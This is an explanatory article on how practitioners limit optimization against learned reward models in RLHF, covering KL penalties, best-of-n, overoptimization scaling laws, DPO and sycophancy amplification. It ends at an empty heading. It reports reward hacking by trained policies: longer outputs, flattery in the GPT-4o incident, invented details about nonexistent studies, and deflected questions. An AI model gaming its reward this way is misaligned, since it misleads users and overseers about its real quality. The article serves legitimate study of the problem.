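# How practitioners set the strength of optimization against learned reward models

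## Learned rewards and the settings that limit optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. It is useful because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but most people can pick the better of two. Developers collect many of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well with the second model.

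A reward model's score only approximates what people want. A little optimization against it usually makes responses better. With more, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which is called overoptimization. Practitioners therefore have to choose how strongly to optimize, which they do by setting a few numbers, such as the weight on a penalty, the number of samples or the number of training steps.

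### From comparisons to a reward model

OpenAI's early work on summarization set the pattern. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labelers a Reddit post with two summaries of it and asked which was better. They released 64,832 such comparisons. Their reward model began as a language model already fine-tuned to write summaries, to which they added one layer that outputs a single number. Training then lowers this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

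loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the labeler chose, y_l is the one the labeler rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability that the labeler would choose y_w. All logarithms here are natural. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which how often people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' hidden quality scores.

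The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their model's rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

The reward model also learned an unintended bias toward longer summaries. In one check, labelers made small edits to improve summaries. When the edits also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A language model trained against that reward model can raise its score by writing longer summaries.

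The proxy reward is the score being optimized, and the gold reward is the measure of true quality it stands in for, ideally human judgment. Because human judgment is expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Many later experiments use the same setup. Human judgment is itself noisy. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

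### Two ways to use the score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so it can be treated as a policy. The reference policy is the model before preference training.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The updated policy then generates the next batch. The best-known algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps each updated policy close to the previous one. This limits how fast the policy drifts from its starting point but not how far, since many small updates can add up to a large change.

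Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The reference policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This simple method can compete with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, best-of-64 outperformed the reinforcement-learning version of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Part of the reason may be that the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts. However, best-of-64 requires generating 64 responses for every answer.

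### KL divergence

Either method ends with a distribution over responses that differs from the reference policy's. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π_ref can be estimated by drawing responses from π for many prompts, taking the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under π than under π_ref, and averaging the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 1 nat, the policy's own responses are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were under the reference policy, and at 10 nats they are about 22,000 times as probable.

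The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is an average over all possible responses, which are too many to sum over, so practitioners estimate it from samples. In *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes sampling text from the policy, computing its log-probability under both models, and subtracting the reference model's value from the policy's.

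As Lambert points out, KL divergence is not a true distance, though people often say "KL distance". Swapping the two distributions changes the result. With the policy as the first argument, KL divergence heavily penalizes text that the reference policy would almost never generate, and lightly penalizes text that the policy has stopped generating. A policy can therefore lose quite a lot of variety at a small KL divergence. For example, a policy that drops half of the reference policy's output, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

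### The penalized objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning against a reward model usually aims at the score minus a charge for drift:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference policy. At the optimum, further drift would raise the reward at a rate of β units per nat. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those in the reward model's training data.

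This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by exp(r/β), and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to 1. To see why this is optimal, note that dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which equals the average of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. Normalizing the denominator with Z(x) gives π*, so this average is the KL divergence from π to π* minus log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at π = π*.

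In this illustration, a prompt has three possible responses. The reference probabilities below come from an example in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), and the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are made up.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30% | 11% | 0.1% |
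| B | 1 | 60% | 61% | 10% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 28% | 90% |
| Average reward | | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.90 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.18 | 1.79 |

For β = 1 the multiplied weights are 0.3, 0.6 × e = 1.63 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.67, gives the probabilities in the column. The first 0.18 nats of KL divergence raised the expected reward by 0.36, and the next 1.61 nats raised it by only about twice as much. If response C is actually bad and its score is a mistake, the policy gives the bad answer about a quarter of the time at β = 1 and nine times out of ten at β = 0.25.

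The solution depends on the reward r and the coefficient β only through their ratio, r/β. Doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving β, so a published β means little without the scale of its reward model's scores.

As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring response. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore treats the penalty as necessary to keep the ideal policy from being degenerate, but notes that some recent methods omit it. Those methods mostly use verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a unit test or a known answer. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization. Practitioners who use a learned reward without a penalty have to limit optimization another way, usually by deciding when to stop.

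The same solution yields a third method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves it for the reward, which gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z(x). Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the Z term cancels in the pairwise loss, leaving only the policy and the reference policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes that loss on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. DPO still uses a learned reward, because the policy's log-ratios serve as the reward and are learned from the same limited set of comparisons.

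### What each setting does

Training starts from the reference policy and may stop long before it reaches the ideal solution, so β is only one of several settings that limit optimization.

| Setting | Meaning | More optimization when it is |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient (β) | The price of one nat of drift, in units of reward | Lower |
| KL budget (K) | The largest KL divergence that the developer will allow | Larger |
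| n in best-of-n | The number of responses from which the reward model picks | Larger |
| Step budget | The number of training updates planned in advance | Larger |
| Learning rate | The size of each update | Higher |
| Stopping point | The update at which training ends, or the earlier checkpoint that the developer keeps | Later |
| DPO β | The counterpart of β inside the DPO loss | Lower |

In reinforcement learning, these settings together affect how far the policy moves from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the divergence. A short run with a low β can end closer to its starting point than a long run with a high β. The KL divergence a run reached is therefore more informative than β alone.

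### How far best-of-n moves the policy

For best-of-n there is no need to measure the drift, because a formula gives it:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

OpenAI's post gives a rough explanation. Keeping only the top 1/n of a distribution produces a new distribution that has a KL divergence of exactly log n nats from the original, and picking the best of n samples selects slightly less strictly. The exact result comes from ranking all possible responses by score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single sample has a rank u that is uniform on this scale, and the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

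| n | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate over a single sample, by the reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | over 99.99% |

The last column is the bound n/(n + 1), which Beirami and colleagues proved. If n of n + 1 samples belong to best-of-n, the top sample is one of them with that probability. Going from 64 samples to 1,000 raises the bound by less than one and a half percentage points and adds 2.7 nats.

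The derivation assumes that no two samples can tie. A language model has a finite set of responses and can produce the same one twice, and Beirami and colleagues proved that in this case the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely responses, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-response example above, best-of-4 has a true KL divergence of 0.45 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. At n = 60,000, the true value is 2.30 nats and the formula gives 10.0.

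The size of the error depends on the prompt. If no single response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. For n = 64 and a most likely response with a probability of one in a million, the error stays under 0.01 nats. Long open-ended answers should meet that condition easily, but short factual ones do not. On prompts like "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose with Google's Gemma 9B even at n around 20. The error makes published curves that rely on the formula overstate how far best-of-n drifts for the reward it gains.

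Best-of-n earns nearly as much reward as is possible for its KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, published in 2026, derives the exact limit on the reward achievable at a given KL divergence, and best-of-n stays close to that limit throughout the paper's experiments. In the three-response example, best-of-4 reaches an average reward of 1.34 at a KL divergence of 0.45 nats, while the ideal policy would need 0.39 nats to reach the same reward.

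In practice, reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the methods search, since best-of-n stays near the reference policy while each reinforcement-learning update starts from the result of the last. They warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without affecting either the learned reward or the true one, and a well-aimed change that adds little KL divergence can alter behavior a great deal. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. By the best-of-n formula, 10 nats corresponds to an n of about 60,000, but this conversion gives no reason to expect that best-of-60,000 would produce equally good summaries.

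### Why no setting is safe by default

The mathematics so far takes the reward as given, but a reward model is learned from comparisons that cover a limited range of responses, mostly written by the reference policy or similar policies. Stiennon and colleagues described their reward model as trained on a small amount of data from a "relatively narrow distribution of summaries". Optimization then moves the policy toward the responses that score highest, and so away from the kind that labelers compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the resulting loss of accuracy the reward-model generalization gap.

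Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited comparisons from the original source would not keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. They reason that a reward model cannot represent human judgment exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the training data. After the first update, the policy writes a different mix of responses, for which a different approximation would generally be better. The argument would not apply to a reward model flexible enough to match human judgment everywhere, but there is little reason to think anyone has one.

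In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, Ackermann and colleagues found that the reward model started out accurate on the initial policy's actions but quickly became less accurate as the policy moved. The true reward rose for a while and then fell. To address this in language models, they periodically retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resembled the current policy's output. On summarization with a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. Tuning β in ordinary PPO also helped, but less. After each retraining, they also measured the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, because the region where the reward model was accurate had moved. How much drift is safe depends on the reward model and its data, and a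 β copied from another project doesn't account for either.

Testing on held-out data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not catch overoptimization. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert uses this to distinguish overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so a held-out set exposes it, but an overoptimized policy earns high proxy reward on new prompts too. Lambert concludes that overoptimization is a problem of measurement, not generalization. This is compatible with the idea of a generalization gap because Lambert is describing the policy, while the gap is in the reward model, whose accuracy does not carry over to new responses. A held-out set of old comparisons cannot reveal that gap, since it comes from the same narrow range as the training data.

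Such a run can look healthy, as it did in an April 2025 incident at OpenAI that Lambert recounts from the company's postmortem. The reward for an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, included a model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in live comparison tests. Expert testers said it "felt off", but no evaluation before release measured flattery. OpenAI shipped the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model was endorsing almost anything users told it.

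## How true quality changes as optimization increases

In an early study with human judges, part of OpenAI's summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a set of policies against one reward model at a range of KL coefficients, then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers' preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually people liked the summaries less as the predicted preference rose. The reward model was an earlier version than the one used for the project's main results, so the amount of optimization at which quality peaked doesn't carry over to the final model.

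"Learning to summarize from human feedback" compared best-of-n selection using a learned reward model with selection using ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts word overlaps with a reference summary. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. A proxy's accuracy also depends on which model produced the outputs it scores. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained on human feedback.

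### A gold model in place of the labelers

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. OpenAI had trained it for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. For each pair of responses to a prompt, the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which avoided the noise of human labeling. They held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They dropped two even smaller proxies because these barely beat chance.

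They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the gold score. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one, so a gold score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

Gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With d = √KL, these formulas fit the gold curves:

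best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the paper, unrelated to the KL coefficient) differ between proxies and between the two methods. Roughly, a is how fast gold reward rises at first, and b is how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change to the policy, so the formulas use its square root, d, which behaves like a distance.

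Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted scores well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula was tested less strictly. They fitted its constants on the early part of each run and checked them on the rest, but they had already seen the whole range when they chose the form. This formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start. Alternatives without that defect either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

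The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Results for single prompts are much messier, so a handful of them can't show where the peak is. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was the highest of all.

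### Where the peak lies

The peak is where the derivative of R with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is a − 2b·d, so

d* = a/(2b), with a peak gold reward of a²/(4b).

(The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted maximum scores gives a/(2b), which is the location of the peak and not its height.)

In an invented case with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, true quality peaks at d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Setting log n − (n − 1)/n equal to 6.25 gives n ≈ 1,400.

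| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.335 | 54% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.494 | 79% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.573 | 92% |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 0.625 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.581 | 93% |

The curve is very flat around its top. Rearranging the formula gives a loss of b·(d − d*)² for missing the peak, and in this case 64 samples already achieve 92% of the best possible gain with less than a twentieth of the samples needed to reach the peak. The peak is also hard to locate. If b were 10% higher, the peak would fall at an n of about 480, and if it were 10% lower, at about 6,100. Because the curve is so flat, errors of this size lose little quality.

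For reinforcement learning the derivative is a − b·log d − b, which gives

d* = exp(a/b − 1), with a peak gold reward of b·d*.

Here the location of the peak depends exponentially on the ratio a/b. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, again invented values, the peak is at d* = 4.48, or 20 nats. Raising b to 0.22 would move the peak to 13 nats, and lowering it to 0.18 would move the peak to 35 nats. The curve is flat near its peak here too, so a policy that stopped at 13 or 35 nats when the true peak was at 20 would lose less than 5% of the gain.

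The formulas also predict when true quality falls back to the starting model's level. For best-of-n, this happens at d = a/b, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it happens at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. If the formulas hold that far out, a developer who goes to twice the peak's KL divergence loses some quality but is still well ahead of the starting model.

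Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so the KL divergence at which one method peaks can't serve as a target for the other. The constants don't transfer either. If those from the best-of-n example applied to reinforcement learning, the formula would put the peak at nearly 3,000 nats. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward was a better scale for comparing the two methods. The gold reward curves looked much more alike when plotted against it, though not identical. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and then reached a higher peak.

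### What moves the peak

The size of the reward model mattered a lot. The coefficient b fell smoothly as reward models grew, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same coefficient a for every reward model size and let b account for the whole difference. When a is fixed, a smaller b means that true quality peaks later and higher.

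More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the constants followed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed a law in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

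Recent work agrees that reward models tend to be better optimization targets when they are larger or trained on more data. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. At best-of-64, that share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used judges that write out a verdict on two stories instead of returning a number. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger judges generally led to stories that the gold model rated higher, and this continued when the judge was larger than the policy.

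Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak support for this. Raychev and colleagues' results count against any simple version of that hypothesis. Their judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on held-out pairs than those that answered directly, but training against the direct judges led to a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among checkpoints of a single judge, one with 79.2% accuracy gave better training results than a later one with 82.3%. However, the gold model was itself a direct-answer judge from the same model family, so it may have favored outputs trained against similar judges. When a different model judged outputs from two of the eight comparisons, those trained against direct judges won only 42 of 80 times.

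In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less, but true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tested only two sizes, and later evidence is mixed. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, one with 4 billion around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run, at about step 460. With direct judges, the larger policies did better and showed no early decline. These peaks are measured in training steps, and a larger policy may cover more KL divergence per step, so the results don't strictly contradict the earlier finding. Still, a step count tuned on a small policy may be too high for a large one.

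### Noise does not explain the decline

Part of the gap between proxy and gold reward comes from plain selection on noise. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality X plus an independent error Z. The response with the highest score is then partly good and partly lucky. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected quality of a response with proxy score c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

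Selecting for higher proxy reward favors both true quality and error, in proportion to their variances. If the error has a third of the variance of true quality, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, three quarters of a point of real improvement. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The fraction is always positive, so under this account gold reward keeps growing, though more slowly than proxy reward. The account therefore cannot explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. They attribute the gap between a and the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart. They attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its learned rules no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always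 better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and continue to do so for answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

The conclusion about noise depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent and light-tailed (extreme values are exponentially rare), true quality can rise without limit as the KL coefficient shrinks, assuming quality itself has no ceiling. If the error is heavy-tailed, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the average quality of high-scoring responses falls back to that of the starting policy. They tested two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed on the whole.

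If the error in the score is independent of quality, selecting on the score cannot push average quality below where it started, even when the error is heavy-tailed, because better responses are always at least as likely as worse ones to score highly. A policy that ends up worse than its starting point is therefore evidence that the errors depend on the response. Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

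The three-response example from the previous section shows how such an error can make true quality rise and then fall. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. Suppose their true qualities are 0, 1 and 0, so the reward model is wrong only about C, which it scores highest. Average true quality is 0.60 under the reference policy. As β decreases, the policy first shifts probability away from A, and average quality rises to 0.63 at β = 1.8. Probability then shifts toward C, and average quality falls to 0.61 at β = 1 and 0.10 at β = 0.25.

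An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant on every response. Such a proxy ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n against it causes no decline at any n. Decline depends on whether the errors favor bad responses near the top of the ranking.

### Later replications, and a plateau

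The 2022 experiment used OpenAI's private models, and several groups have since repeated it in some form. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) replicated it with open Pythia models and a different gold model. Under PPO, true quality again rose and then fell. Under best-of-n, the decline was hard to see at feasible sample sizes, so the researchers added 25% label noise to make it clearer. A developer using best-of-n with a decent proxy and an ordinary n may therefore never reach the peak in true quality.

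The pattern also appears when the reward is a rubric, a list of criteria for the response to meet. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on a separate health benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Wang and colleagues got a different result in October 2026. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against learned reward models for 600 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.005, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, but gold reward leveled off instead of falling. In one run it peaked at step 370 and stayed flat, and the largest drop from a peak in any of the four policy and proxy pairings was about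 0.10 standard deviations.

Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for their plateau in gold reward, and Gao and colleagues had left that penalty out of most of their runs. The two results are easy to reconcile, because Gao and colleagues found that a penalty acted much like early stopping. Once a policy stops drifting, its gold reward stays flat however long training continues. A plateau therefore doesn't mean that the proxy has become safe to optimize harder. Wang and colleagues' exploratory run with a looser penalty did lose some gold reward after its peak, though only 0.067 standard deviations.

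Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model as the policy moves also changes the curve. Gao and colleagues applied their formula to this case. If training covers the distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model every time and the same constants, the total is k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)), which exceeds the single-round result by b·d·log k. The second round adds 0.69·b·d, the third 0.41·b·d and the fourth 0.29·b·d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulation, with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Under the formula, the gain from each added round also shrinks, but it never reaches zero.

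### The same curve in direct preference methods

DPO can also be overoptimized, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. For each method, they tried seven values of β or the equivalent parameter. The gold reward was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones.

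Win rate again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs that were allowed to drift far from the starting model usually did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. IPO was the least prone to this decline. The smallest models declined almost at once. In direct methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model too. The result therefore fits Gao and colleagues' finding on proxy size, though it at first appears to conflict with their finding on policy size.

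Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as their formula. This is the form of their best-of-n formula. Both curves rise steeply and then bend gradually, and the data were not enough to show which is correct. The square-root scale has worked more consistently across methods than either exact formula.

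Quality can decline even when a method never queries a reward model on new text. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which constrains only the responses in the dataset. In their smallest example there are three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. The DPO loss is minimized if the first two are equally likely. A policy can meet that condition by giving them half the probability each, or by putting nearly all of it on the third response, which no labeler judged. In a toy problem, all three methods shifted probability onto responses outside the data.

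The usual training statistics did not predict the decline in quality. For DPO and SLiC, win rate had little or no relation to how accurately the model's implicit reward classified the preference pairs. For IPO, the relation was weak and arose only because larger models did better on both measures. Penalizing length did not eliminate the decline.

### When optimization amplifies a particular trait

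A gold score is one number, and a model can improve on average while some particular fault gets worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens for sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. Let g be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if not. For the ideal policy at KL coefficient β, the change in the trait's frequency on a prompt is

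change in frequency = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

where the covariance is over the reference policy's responses and Z is the same normalizing constant as before. (Their own β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so in their paper a larger β means more optimization.) The trait spreads exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among responses that have it than among those that don't. It can spread quickly only where the reference policy is undecided: if it almost never agrees with the user, there is little to amplify.

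Weak optimization favors the kind of response with the higher average reward. Under strong optimization the highest scores matter most, so a kind of response that weak optimization makes rarer can become more common. Suppose every honest correction scores 1, while agreeing responses score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 once in ten. Agreement averages only 0.3, so weak optimization makes it rarer. At a given β, agreement increases if its average exp(r/β) is higher than that of correction, and a lower β means stronger optimization. At β = 2 the averages are 1.35 for agreeing and 1.65 for correcting, so agreement still declines. At β = 1 they are 2.91 and 2.72, so agreement increases. A check at one β can therefore give the wrong answer for another.

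Best-of-n follows the same rule, except that it replaces the weight exp(r/β) with each response's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, raised to the power n − 1.

To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. As predicted, best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts as n grew and decreased it on the others. Averaging over all the prompts would therefore have hidden part of the loss of honesty.

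They attribute the bias to the comparisons, in which labelers may favor a response that feels supportive or matches their own mistaken belief. The theory assumes unlimited data and exact optimization, and they varied optimization strength only for best-of-n.

Optimization should not amplify a behavior if the proxy gives it no more reward than the alternative. Wang and colleagues' experiment tests this under real reinforcement learning. Their proxies gave about the same reward to responses that adopted the user's wrong answer and to responses that didn't, although the gold models scored the latter clearly higher. As expected, sycophancy hardly changed in any run. Other faults grew in whichever direction the proxy rewarded. Policies trained against one proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies when answering 97% to 100% of test questions. Policies trained against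 another learned to deflect and left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Yet average gold reward ended higher than it started in every pairing of policy and proxy.

*CriticHack* (2026), a robotics paper, applies the formula to full reinforcement learning against visual reward models and makes the prediction before training. Overall task success rose, but one kind of failure became more common. The researchers measured both from the simulator's state, independently of the reward.

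The covariance rule also applies to the gold curve if g stands for true quality instead of a trait. Differentiating the ideal policy's formula shows that, as 1/β increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and proxy reward over the responses the policy currently writes. Gold reward stops rising when that covariance reaches zero. In the three-response example this happens at β = 1.8, and at lower β the responses with higher proxy scores are worse on average, much as Stiennon and colleagues' labelers found in 2020. A developer can estimate this covariance by having people, or a stronger model, rate a few hundred of the policy's latest responses and comparing the ratings with the proxy's scores on the same prompts.

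## What published training reports disclose about their settings

Three training reports, from 2020, 2021 and 2026, show which settings developers chose and how much they disclosed about the choice. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, extended the method to whole novels by having a model summarize short passages and then summarize the summaries. *Rufus-Air* (2026) is a recipe that takes an open base model with 106 billion parameters through eight training stages. Only the last stage, preference training, uses a learned reward model. An early coding stage uses a verifiable reward, and in a web search stage after it, another language model grades the answers against known ones.

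In this table, "not stated" means that the developers did not give the information where they described the run.

| Training run | KL coefficient | Other values tried | Reason given | Evidence for the choice | KL divergence reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.05 | A range, in a separate experiment | Not stated | Human labels, but with an earlier reward model | Not stated for the main models |
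| Wu and colleagues, book summaries | 0.02 for most runs | 0.01 and 0.03 | To reach a KL range that seemed reasonable | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Rufus-Air*, coding | 0, later 0.000001 | Not stated | Stability | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Rufus-Air*, web search | 0.001 | 0 | To limit the rise in entropy | Entropy with and without the penalty | Not stated |
| *Rufus-Air*, preference training | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

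All three reports include at least one KL coefficient, but only the two older ones, both from OpenAI, give one for training against a learned preference model. Both of those projects tried several values. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 0.02 and tested values up to 2.0 on the smallest version. Only Stiennon and colleagues compared values using a gold measure, and no report gives the KL divergence its final model reached. A sample of three reports, two from the same laboratory, can't show how common these omissions are.

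### How the developers chose

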